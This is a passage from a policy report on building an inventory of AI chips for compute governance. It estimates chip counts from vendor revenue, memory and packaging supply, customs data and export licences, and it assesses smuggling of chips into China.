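| Main user | A developer in country C, renting 8,000 chips |
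| Connections | One network linking 1,200 servers |
| Status | 9,600 installed, 240 in storage, 160 broken |
| Date | 31 December 2026 |
| Source | Server builder's invoices for 9,200 chips; a reseller's invoice for 800 |

All 10,000 chips count toward A's total by location and B's total by ownership, and 8,000 count toward C's total by use. The source field shows that the evidence is weakest for the 800 chips from the reseller. Inspectors could record these chips' serial numbers on a first visit, which would give them continuity of knowledge from that day but not before.

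A minimal version would hold only totals for each site:

| Site | Chips | H100e | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northmoor 1, country A | 10,000 | 10,000 | 31 December 2026 |

A count of the chips at each site is enough for a material balance, and takes much less time to compile than a list of serial numbers. But it wouldn't show whether the same chips had been counted twice. Suppose Northmoor Cloud declared 10,000 chips at a second site that had only 8,000. It could move 2,000 chips there from the first site between the two inspections, and both totals would look right. A list of serial numbers would show that those chips belonged to the first site.

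### How much detail to share

The fields that help inspectors most are often the ones owners most want to keep secret. A list of customers would show competitors who is building a large model. Even serial numbers could let a rival estimate a vendor's output if the vendor numbered its chips in order. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator with detailed reports on companies' use of computing power would be an unusually attractive target for spies, and that its staff could take what they had learned to a competitor or another country.

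States have accepted similar risks before. Baker points out that nearly all of them agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. They did not have to make this information public. Scher and colleagues note that START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, included a classified agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams.

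An inventory could record full entries but share only part of each. The public might see national totals, and other governments might see totals for each site. Owners might keep serial numbers and customer names under seal until inspectors needed them.

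## Counting the chips that were made and sold

Outsiders can estimate the number of chips more easily than any other field in the inventory, because listed companies have to report their revenue. Dividing the revenue from a chip by its price gives a rough count.

### From revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales database explains how to estimate the number of chips Nvidia has sold. The calculation starts with the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre division and subtracts revenue from networking, the cables and switches that connect chips. This leaves "compute" revenue, which was $102.3 billion of the division's $115.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI divides the compute revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's managers say when they present results. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to get the number of chips,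 and converts that number into H100e.

The quarter that ended in April 2025 makes a good example because Nvidia gave several useful figures for it. Sales of the H20 were $4.6 billion, or about 13% of compute revenue, so compute revenue was about 4.6 / 0.13 = $35.4 billion. Blackwell chips brought in nearly 70% of that, or $24.8 billion. The remaining $6.0 billion came from H100s and H200s. With prices from the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, the count looks like this:

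| | Blackwell | H100 and H200 | H20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $24.8 billion | $6.0 billion | $4.6 billion | $35.4 billion |
| Average price | $37,200 | $25,600 | $11,400 | |
| Chips | 667,000 | 234,000 | 404,000 | 1,305,000 |
| H100e per chip | 2.5 | 1 | 0.15 | |
| H100e | 1,667,000 | 234,000 | 61,000 | 1,962,000 |

The H20s were almost a third of the chips but only 3% of the capacity. (The table skips a deduction of 1% to 5% that Epoch AI makes for software and cloud services.)

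### What a wrong price does to the count

If the true average price of a Blackwell that quarter was 10% higher than the estimate, at about $40,900, the same revenue would have paid for 606,000 chips, 9% fewer than the table shows. If the true price was 10% lower, it would have paid for 741,000, or 11% more. The table would overstate capacity by about 150,000 H100e in the first case and understate it by about 185,000 in the second.

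An error in the split between models changes the total less. If 5% of the quarter's compute revenue came from H100s and H200s instead of Blackwells, Nvidia sold about 48,000 fewer Blackwells and 69,000 more of the older chips. The total chip count would rise by less than 2%, and capacity would fall by about 2.5%. An inventory that lists each model separately would still have the wrong counts for both the Blackwells and the older chips.

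Prices are uncertain partly because Nvidia sells some chips on their own and others inside complete servers. Most Blackwells go into racks of 72. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis put the price of such a rack at $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while the bank HSBC estimated $36,000. Some of that money counts as networking revenue, and other companies assemble some of the racks. Epoch AI settled on $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, which it describes as a "somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower range. If it has misjudged how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from server parts, its prices for several chip models will be wrong in the same direction, so the errors won't cancel out.

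Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has provided one direct check on shipment estimates. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its combined total is about 2% below Huang's, but its Blackwell figure is about 15% too low. The missing 460,000 Blackwells would provide about 1.15 million H100e, enough for 115 clusters of 10,000 H100e.

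Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices partly to bring its count nearer to Huang's, so the closer match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it seems, and the Blackwell comparison is a better test of the method.

Other vendors publish less. For AMD, You and colleagues start from the company's statement that its AI chips earned more than $5 billion in 2024. They estimate that the chips' share of data-centre revenue fell from about half at the end of that year to about 30% in the second quarter of 2025. They put the price of one model, the MI325X, at $10,000 to $20,000, so the same revenue could imply twice as many chips at the lowest price as at the highest. Counting Google's and Huawei's chips requires other methods.

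### The limit set by components

Every AI chip uses up some of the world's output of processor wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. If an estimate implies that vendors used more of these than suppliers made, it must be too high. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components gives three formulas:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (processors per wafer × share of processors that work × share of packages that work)

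packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that work)

spending on memory = (chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte) ÷ share of packages that work

The share of working packages appears in all three because a failed package usually wastes the processor and memory inside it.

Running the memory formula backwards gives a maximum number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world market for high-bandwidth memory was worth $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's B300, the later and larger version of Blackwell, carries 288 GB. At $15 per gigabyte, its memory costs $4,320, so the whole quarter's supply would be enough for:

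$11.2 billion / $4,320 ≈ 2.6 million B300s

Packaging failures would lower this number. A claim that Nvidia had made 5 million B300s from that quarter's memory would have to be false. But the limit depends on the memory price, for which Epoch AI gives a general range of $10 to $20 per gigabyte. The maximum is 3.9 million chips at $10 and 1.9 million at $20. The limit also depends on the chip model. The B200 carries 192 GB, so the same memory, priced at $15 per gigabyte, would be enough for 3.9 million of them.

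Memory and packaging data limit the possible number of AI chips much more tightly than wafer data do. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025 and 87% of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the packaging process that nearly all advanced AI chips need. They used about 10% of TSMC's capacity for advanced processors, and phone and computer chips took most of the rest. An inspector who knew only TSMC's total wafer output couldn't rule out that several times as many AI chips were made as the vendors reported. With the memory figures, the inspector could calculate that the remaining tenth of high-bandwidth memory was worth about $3.5 billion, enough for roughly 800,000 B300s at $15 per gigabyte.

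The unassigned share of the memory market can also reveal stockpiles of memory that records of finished chips would miss. It rose to 36%, or about $2.65 billion, in the last quarter of 2024, just before the United States restricted memory exports to China, and fell to 15% in the next quarter. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent Chinese companies about 7 million memory stacks in December 2024, which Epoch AI values at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion.

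The limit is approximate. Memory makers don't consistently report what they earn from high-bandwidth memory, so Epoch AI estimates the total by dividing one maker's estimated revenue by an analyst firm's estimate of its market share. Epoch AI also assumes that processors go into a chip about ten weeks before the vendor sells it, and packaging and memory about eight weeks before, so the chips sold in one quarter partly use up the previous quarter's supply. It trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones.

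Outside estimates of packaging mostly agree with Epoch AI's. For 2024, the bank JP Morgan put Nvidia's use at 192,000 packaging wafers, and Epoch AI put it at 187,000. The gap is larger for Broadcom, which orders Google's chips. For 2025, JP Morgan estimated 96,000 wafers for Broadcom, which may include chips for other customers, while Epoch AI estimated 81,000 for Google alone. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so outsiders can't tell whether its estimates are independent of Epoch AI's.

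In one case, packaging data proved more accurate than an estimate built from data centres. Morgan Stanley's packaging-based forecast for Trainium2 had looked too low once Epoch AI counted the chips in two large Amazon sites. According to the *Changelog* for its sales database, Epoch AI cut its estimate of all Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March 2026, after finding figures that Amazon had disclosed. Epoch AI now uses quarterly figures for 2025 that add up to about 1.09 million, just under Morgan Stanley's lower figure of 1.1 million.

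### The world total

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that vendors had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. It assumed that chips start running three months after they are sold. By coincidence, the number of physical chips sold was also about 20 million, because many less powerful chips, such as older TPUs, offset the more powerful new ones.

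The 20 million figure replaced the estimate of more than 15 million that Epoch AI published in January 2026. Most of the increase probably came from one more quarter of sales, since the Nvidia data behind the January estimate ran only to October. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of the largest vendors, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total for the five companies in the chart. This implies a total of about 4.5 million H100e, so more than a fifth of all the capacity sold by the end of 2025 was sold in that quarter.

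AI computing capacity is growing so fast that figures from the end of 2025 are already well out of date. If capacity kept growing at the 2.6-fold annual rate that Epoch AI reported later in 2026, it reached about 41 million H100e by the end of September. This is an extrapolation, and a baseline inventory would need an actual count for its own date.

A world total should be more accurate than Epoch AI's estimates for individual chip models and quarters, since some of the errors cancel out. The revisions give a rough idea of how much error is left. The cut to the Trainium2 estimate removed about 0.7 million H100e. An earlier update raised the estimated capacity of Google's TPUs by 36% but the number of units by only about 5%, because Google seemed to have moved to newer models sooner than Epoch AI had thought. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for its ownership database describes a mistake that had added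 about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to the database's total. Judging by these revisions, the world total could easily be wrong by 10%, which would have been 2 million H100e at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's sales total leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though Epoch thinks they make far fewer than Google and Amazon do. It also leaves out chips that a vendor has made but not sold. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once exports were allowed. Counting them would add 3.5% to the total of 20 million.

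Companies record unsold chips in their accounts at what they cost to make. Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 to make and sells for around $25,000. Dividing the recorded value of the inventory by the selling price would therefore count only about a seventh of the chips.

### Dividing the total among owners

To find out who owns Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts again from revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership estimates explains that Nvidia regularly says what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. For most of 2025, large cloud companies accounted for about half, a group that Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide the revenue between companies, then adjusts them until they fit Nvidia's statements:

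| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% |

Spending on buildings and equipment provides another check. Meta's total spending grew quickly in 2025. If its share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's budget during an AI boom. That seems unlikely, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of the share to 13%.

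The largest customers also get more chips for their money. If they make up a fraction h of the market and receive a discount d, they get more chips per dollar than the average buyer by a factor of:

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

If buyers of half the chips get a 10% discount, they get 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, times as many chips per dollar as they would at the average price. If Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025, it spent about $7.4 billion. Microsoft had no reason to buy H20s, which Nvidia made for China, so that money would have bought about 24% of the other chips, including 161,000 Blackwells. The discount raises the number of Blackwells to about 170,000.

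Epoch AI then adds the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and AMD's, most of which it assigns to Meta and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first, with about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world's capacity. TPUs make up almost 4 million of that. By this count, the five companies hold 71% of all the capacity sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI has also described their share as about two-thirds. The gap is no larger than the method's ordinary revisions, since removing 1 million H100e of other companies' chips from the total would raise a two-thirds share to 70%.

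Chips are much easier to count when the companies that own them publish their own numbers. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, told US regulators that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and it reported its power capacity every quarter after that. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that it owned 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 507,000 to 534,000, or less than 3% either way. The interval for the TPUs is much wider, from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e.

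About 3.4 million H100e remain after counting the five companies, CoreWeave, Elon Musk's xAI and customers in China. Epoch AI thinks most of the Nvidia chips in this group may belong to neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Some belong to projects that governments outside the United States have promoted to build their own AI capacity. An inventory would most need to identify these owners, and there are at least dozens of them.

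### What sales estimates leave out

Each row of Epoch AI's sales data covers one chip type in one quarter. The row for H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2024, for example, gives 681,252 chips, with a 90% interval of 580,308 to 796,953. The table has no columns for serial numbers, owners or locations, so even if its counts were exact, an inspector couldn't use it to determine whether a particular chip in a particular building was among the 681,252.

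Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns chips but not where they are, and notes that American companies often build data centres abroad. A country could therefore host many chips that appear only under a foreign company's name. The companies also sometimes share ownership with others. For example, outside investors have a stake in one of xAI's two main sites, but Epoch AI assigns all the chips there to xAI.

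Resales are a bigger problem. Nvidia books the revenue when it delivers a chip to its immediate customer, often a server builder, which may take weeks or months to pass the machine on. If the buyer then resells the server, Nvidia receives no further revenue and the estimate doesn't change. The resale doesn't affect the world total, but the inventory would list the wrong owner and perhaps the wrong country. Customs and licence records can sometimes show the move if the chip crosses a border.

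### Records that would replace the estimates

Epoch AI says it relies heavily on the public part of analysts' research. The companies have far better information, and an inventory with access to it could skip most of the steps above.

A vendor's delivery records are the most valuable source, because they should show how many chips of each model went to each customer, and when. With them, nobody would need to guess prices or split revenue between models. Orders are less reliable. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion worth of Blackwell racks, and the buyers cancelled or delayed some of those orders after the racks overheated. An inventory should therefore count deliveries and use orders only to anticipate future ones. If the vendor also recorded the serial numbers in each delivery, inspectors could match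 them to the chips in a building.

Warranty and support files could show what happened to chips after the sale. When an owner sends in a faulty chip or asks for help with one, the vendor may learn its serial number and who has it now. If that isn't the original buyer, the chip has probably changed hands. These files would also help settle how often chips fail. But they cover only the chips whose owners ask for help, and someone with smuggled chips has good reason not to, so a missing support record is very little evidence of where a chip is.

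Foundry and packaging logs matter because a vendor could leave chips out of its own records. TSMC should know how many working packages of each model it shipped to each customer. Inspectors could then apply the material balance to the vendor itself. Suppose TSMC's logs show 1,000,000 packages of one model, and the vendor started with none in stock. The vendor reports 930,000 sold, 50,000 in its warehouse and 15,000 scrapped after testing:

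1,000,000 − 930,000 − 50,000 − 15,000 = 5,000

The vendor would have to explain the other 5,000. Outside estimates can be off by 15% for a whole generation of chips, so they couldn't reveal a gap of 0.5%. The memory makers' shipment logs would provide a further check if a vendor and its packager both understated their numbers.

Server builders' invoices and shipping papers could link a chip's serial number to an address, if the builder recorded which chips it put in each machine. Record-keeping probably varies among builders, so collecting these files would take more work. An early inventory could start with the builders that supply the neoclouds and other small buyers, because the five largest owners can report their own chips.

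## Following shipments through customs and licence records

A vendor's sales records list a chip's first buyer, but chips often cross several borders before anyone installs them. At each border, the exporter and the importer usually have to file customs declarations, and some shipments also need an export licence. Unlike sales estimates, these records can help show which country a chip ended up in.

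### What customs declarations contain

A customs declaration normally gives a product code, the value and weight of the goods, where they came from and where they are going. Published statistics add up the declarations for each code between two countries, usually by month. The declarations themselves also name the importer and exporter, but most governments keep them confidential.

Almost all countries use the same six-digit product codes, called the Harmonized System, and many add their own digits. No six-digit code covers only AI chips. Code 8542.31 includes processors and controllers of every kind, including those in washing machines. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) puts world imports under this code at $304 billion in 2023. The 1.6 million H100e that Epoch AI thinks vendors sold in 2022 and 2023 would have cost about $40 billion at $25,000 each, so AI chips were a small part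 of that trade.

Counts based on customs codes for chips also miss those that arrive inside other products. In *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), AEI, a Washington think tank, notes that the United States reports importing only $40 billion of chips, about 3% of world chip imports. Those imports and domestic production together account for only half of the chips the country uses. Much of the rest comes inside finished goods, including servers.

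Researchers tracking AI chips therefore look mostly at customs codes for computers. The Federal Reserve, in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, adds up trade under three of them: 8471.50 (processing units, including many servers), 8471.80 (other computer units, including many graphics cards) and 8473.30 (computer parts). It warns that this total includes goods unrelated to AI and may leave out AI hardware that importers declare under other codes.

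One way to remove the unrelated goods is to subtract the level of trade from before the AI boom. World imports under the three codes averaged about $23 billion a month in 2022 and reached about $50 billion in July 2025. If ordinary trade had stayed at its 2022 level, AI hardware would account for about $27 billion of the July figure. But imports had fallen to about $16 billion in February 2023, and using that month as the baseline would raise the AI portion to $33 billion, about a quarter more.

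Longer national codes don't solve the problem. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to sort the ten-digit US codes and found that AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. But that category covers everything that goes into building and running AI infrastructure, which is much broader than chips.

Weight can help because AI servers cost far more per kilogram than ordinary ones. Suppose an AI server with eight H100s weighs 125 kg and costs $250,000, or $2,000 per kilogram, while an ordinary server costs $400 per kilogram. A month's imports weigh 100,000 kg and are worth $100 million. If x is the weight of the AI servers:

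2,000x + 400 × (100,000 − x) = 100,000,000

x = 37,500 kg, or 300 AI servers with 2,400 chips

The estimate is very sensitive to the assumed prices. If ordinary servers cost $800 per kilogram, the same imports would contain only about 133 AI servers.

This tracing fails if the declaration is false. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 72 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport that the shipper had declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*). In October they found another 30, declared as electric components and worth about $12.2 million (Associated Press, *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*, 2026). The October servers were worth about $400,000 each, so a shipment declared at its true value would have looked suspicious under almost any code for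 ordinary parts.

### From trade values to national shares

Epoch AI's database of AI chip imports combines customs records with data on domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18% in all other countries.

Any such calculation has to convert money into chips. Suppose a country imports $10 billion of servers in a year, of which $2 billion are ordinary ones, and re-exports $3 billion of AI servers. If the $5 billion of AI servers that stayed all used H100s, they would contain 160,000 chips at $31,250 per chip, including the rest of the server. With Blackwells at $40,000 each, they would contain 125,000 chips but have about 312,500 H100e of capacity. The customs figures would be the same in both cases, so a researcher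 needs vendors' data on which models were selling at the time.

Raw trade figures are rather different from Epoch AI's shares. In July 2025 the United States took 49% of world imports under the Federal Reserve's three codes, while China and Hong Kong took 19%. Some of the difference arises because the codes include ordinary computers and parts, and because these figures cover one month while Epoch AI's shares cover several years. Trade figures can also count the same chip more than once, for example if it enters the United States on a board, goes to Mexico for assembly and returns in a server. Waugh finds that Mexico is a major trading partner of the United States for both imports and exports.

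Hong Kong causes a similar problem. AEI points out that United Nations data treat Hong Kong and China as separate customs territories, so a chip sent from one to the other counts as an export. An estimate of China's share has to exclude that transfer to avoid counting the chip twice.

Epoch AI's 72% is for chips located in the United States, while its 71% estimate is for capacity owned by five American companies. The figures are close by coincidence, since those companies have data centres abroad and other owners have chips in the United States. Applying the import shares to the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would put about 14.4 million in the United States, 2 million in China and 3.6 million elsewhere.

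### Comparing two countries' records

Mirror trade data can test these figures, but the exporter's and the importer's records often disagree even when nobody is smuggling anything. Adding up the Federal Reserve's monthly figures for January to July 2025 gives these totals for trade from Taiwan to the United States:

| Code | US imports from Taiwan | Taiwan's exports to the US |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $27.6 billion | $19.1 billion |
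| 8471.80 | $8.8 billion | $32.7 billion |
| 8473.30 | $23.0 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Total | $59.4 billion | $61.5 billion |

Under code 8471.80, Taiwan recorded almost $24 billion more in computer hardware exports to the United States than the United States recorded in imports from Taiwan. But the two countries' totals across codes differ by only about 3%, so exporters and importers seem to have mostly put the same goods under different codes. Shipment timing also affects the comparison. In February 2025 Taiwan's total was almost 40% higher than the American one, but the gap nearly vanished over the seven months.

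The gap between Malaysia and China is much larger in proportion. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is $3.2 billion, and several things could have caused it:

| Possible cause | How it would create the gap | What to check |
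|---|---|---|
| Different codes | Malaysian exporters declare servers as parts | Malaysia's exports to China under related codes |
| A stop on the way | Malaysia records an export to Singapore or Hong Kong, while China records Malaysia as the origin | Malaysia's server exports to those places |
| Free trade zones | Servers pass through an airport zone without entering Malaysia's trade figures | Records of the zone and the airlines |
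| Freight and insurance | China's import value includes them, but Malaysia's export value doesn't | Typical transport costs |
| Timing | Servers leave Malaysia in December and reach China in January | Monthly figures at each end of the period |
| Smuggling | The exporter hides the servers, but the Chinese importer declares them | Inspections and serial numbers |

Freight and timing can't explain much of it. The World Bank's *Malaysia Trade* confirms that Malaysia's export figures leave out freight and insurance, but if these added 10% to the price, they would account for only about $60 million. Servers usually travel by air, so few would be in transit at the start or end of a two-year period.

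The other innocent causes could explain much more. Chinese customs normally records the country where goods were made, while an exporter may know only their next stop. Malaysia has factories that assemble servers, so a researcher could test this explanation by looking for extra server exports of about the right size from Malaysia to Singapore or Hong Kong. If the cause were different customs codes, Malaysia's recorded exports of computer parts to China should be unusually high.

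Smuggling would also produce this pattern, because the exporter has a stronger reason to lie than the importer. Malaysia has required permits to send US-made AI chips out of the country since July 2025, and US law restricted re-exports to China before that. The Chinese importer doesn't break those rules by declaring a server correctly in China. The seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport make smuggling more plausible, but they involved about 100 servers, too few to show how much of the $3.2 billion smuggling explains.

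If the whole gap were AI servers, it would equal about 100,000 H100s or 80,000 Blackwells, or between 100,000 and 200,000 H100e. That is well below Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025 by all routes. A mirror gap misses any shipment that both sides misdescribe, so even a perfect match between the two countries' figures wouldn't rule out smuggling.

Import records alone can't reveal diversion either. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) relays a social media post about Taiwanese government data, which is weak evidence. According to the post, Malaysia imported about $4.9 billion of GPUs in 2024 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025. At $31,250 to $40,000 per chip, the two figures together amount to 280,000 to 360,000 chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*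 puts the capacity of Malaysia's data centres at 1.4 gigawatts, enough to power about 700,000 chips if the data centres held nothing else, so all the imported chips could have stayed in the country. To find out whether they did, officials would have to apply the material balance to Malaysia as a whole. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether imported chips had been re-exported, which would help supply the figure for removals.

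C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, uses records of individual shipments, which can show the importer and the chip. C4ADS (2026) covered six months of government records and counted only chips named in the documents, so it considers its total almost certainly too low. Such records are much better for following one company than for measuring a whole country's stock of chips.

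### Why an approved export may never happen

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular buyer. Unlike trade statistics, licence files can name the buyer and the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues US chip licences and normally keeps the applications confidential.

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published some export licence records. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868, or about 26%. For example, Nvidia got approval to sell 75,000 H200s to Alibaba and a similar number each to Tencent and ByteDance.

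The licence entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) stresses that the documents don't confirm any deliveries. A licence sets the maximum a company may ship. The customer may order less or nothing, the supplier may have no chips to spare, or either government may change its policy. Nvidia says it has stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips to China.

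Approvals can also count the same demand twice. The ride-hailing company Didi had approval to receive 24,780 Nvidia chips and 75,000 AMD chips, and ByteDance also had approvals for both brands. A customer that wanted 75,000 chips might ask two suppliers to apply and then buy from only one. Requests are even less reliable, since a company has little reason to ask for less than it might want.

Most of the chips in the release seem to be about as powerful as an H100 or somewhat better, so delivering all of them would add at least roughly 880,000 H100e to China's total. If China had 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, an inventory that counted approved chips as delivered would overstate its stock by more than 40%.

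The licensing rules for these chips create other records. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that since January 2026, exporters of H200-class chips have had to identify certain remote users and have the chips tested in the United States before export. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so a legal sale to China should leave a US import record, a test report and a US export record. An inventory could use those records to confirm a delivery, but it would have to subtract the re-exported chips from US imports.

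### What the November 2026 rule records

On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim final rule requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. The rule took effect on 19 November and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, former US official Chris McGuire says the four Asian countries were among the eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies.

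According to the National Law Review (2026), the licence requirement also covers transfers within the five countries. A Malaysian company that resold a server to another Malaysian company would therefore need a US licence. The requirement could create a record of domestic resales, which customs declarations never show, but only if sellers obeyed it.

Sales to companies with headquarters in the United States don't need the new licence if the exporter files a monthly report. The reports contain much more of what an inventory needs than customs statistics do:

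| Inventory field | Customs statistics | Export licence | Monthly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Broad product code | Yes | Product name, stock code and TPP |
| Identifier | No | No serial numbers in the released entries | No serial numbers in the listed fields |
| Quantity | Often, with value and weight | The maximum allowed | Number sent |
| Owner | No | Buyer | All parties and their parent companies |
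| Location | Country | Destination | Final destination |
| Operator or user | No | Sometimes | Any additional end users |
| Date | Month of crossing | Date of approval | Date of transaction |

So the rule requires the most regular delivery data about American companies, which are already the easiest owners to trace. For a Malaysian or Singaporean buyer, BIS would have the licence but might not know how many chips arrived, unless it made delivery reports a condition of the licence. Ordinary US export declarations wouldn't fill this gap, because a server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia doesn't pass through US customs.

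The rule also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre abroad if the exporter knows that the centre provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is equal to about 758 H100s, which would take about 16 days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says exporters must get information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether any are under Chinese ownership or control. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the restricted use, so exporters can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. They should therefore end up with records of who rents chips abroad, which would otherwise be the hardest information to get for an inventory.

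### What the rule leaves out

Most of the new records cover chips sent after 19 November 2026. Suppose inspectors counted 150,000 chips in Malaysia a year later, and the licences and monthly reports accounted for 60,000. The other 90,000 could have arrived before the rule or been smuggled in afterwards, and the new records wouldn't show which. Malaysia's own licence files wouldn't show it either, because Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips.

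Existing data centres are a partial exception. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that those already providing a "significant volume" of computing to the restricted companies need a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, to continue. Their applications could describe chips installed years earlier. The rule doesn't define "significant volume", but the law firm thinks it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. Data centres that serve only other customers don't have to apply.

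The same law firm notes that shipments already on their way could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. Some chips will therefore reach the five countries without a new licence, and anyone compiling an inventory as of the end of 2026 would need the vendors' records to find them.

The 12 million limit applies to each data centre or linked group of data centres. A Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them exceeding it. ChinaTalk also warns that Chinese companies could move their renting to data centres in the United States, because the new rule controls only exports. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is there, so licence records can cover only a minority of it.

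The rule will also make trade statistics harder to interpret for a while. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (The Rakyat Post, *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*, 2026). Imports there may fall sharply and then jump as licences are granted, and smugglers may switch to countries that the rule doesn't list. If AI server imports rose in an unlisted country, researchers would have to work out whether it was building data centres or had become a new transit point.

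The Rakyat Post reported that the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer that had received it legally in late 2025. Customs statistics would have shown only a server going to Malaysia. If BIS required serial numbers in its monthly reports and licence files, it could check any chip that inspectors found against the buyer the exporter had declared, without asking the server's builder.

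## Estimating how many chips were smuggled

Diversion often starts with a legal sale, so the first set of paperwork can be accurate. A server builder sells machines to a company in a country where US rules allow the sale, and the invoice and customs declaration name that company. The company or a broker then sends the machines on to China, and nobody files a document linking the two shipments.

Suppose a firm in country A buys 10,000 chips and secretly sends 4,000 of them to country B. An inventory built from sales records would put all 10,000 in A. Its world total would be right, but A's total would be 4,000 too high and B's 4,000 too low. If the new owners in B later declared their chips honestly, the inventory would count those 4,000 twice. A baseline therefore needs an estimate of how many chips were smuggled.

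### Counting from known cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures cover only chips that physically entered China, not chips abroad that Chinese companies rent.

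The estimate combines two models. The diversion model starts from chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and the resale model starts from chips on sale in China. A smuggled chip normally passes through both stages, so the models should give similar totals.

The diversion model uses twelve cases from indictments and press investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and almost 90% of that capacity comes from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI doesn't treat this sum as a minimum, because courts haven't tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers got there, and between none and all of the chips missing from Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Taking the middle of each range and counting the smaller cases in full gives:

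| Case | Alleged H100e | Share counted | H100e counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 75% | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 50% | 56,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 28,000 | 100% | 28,000 |
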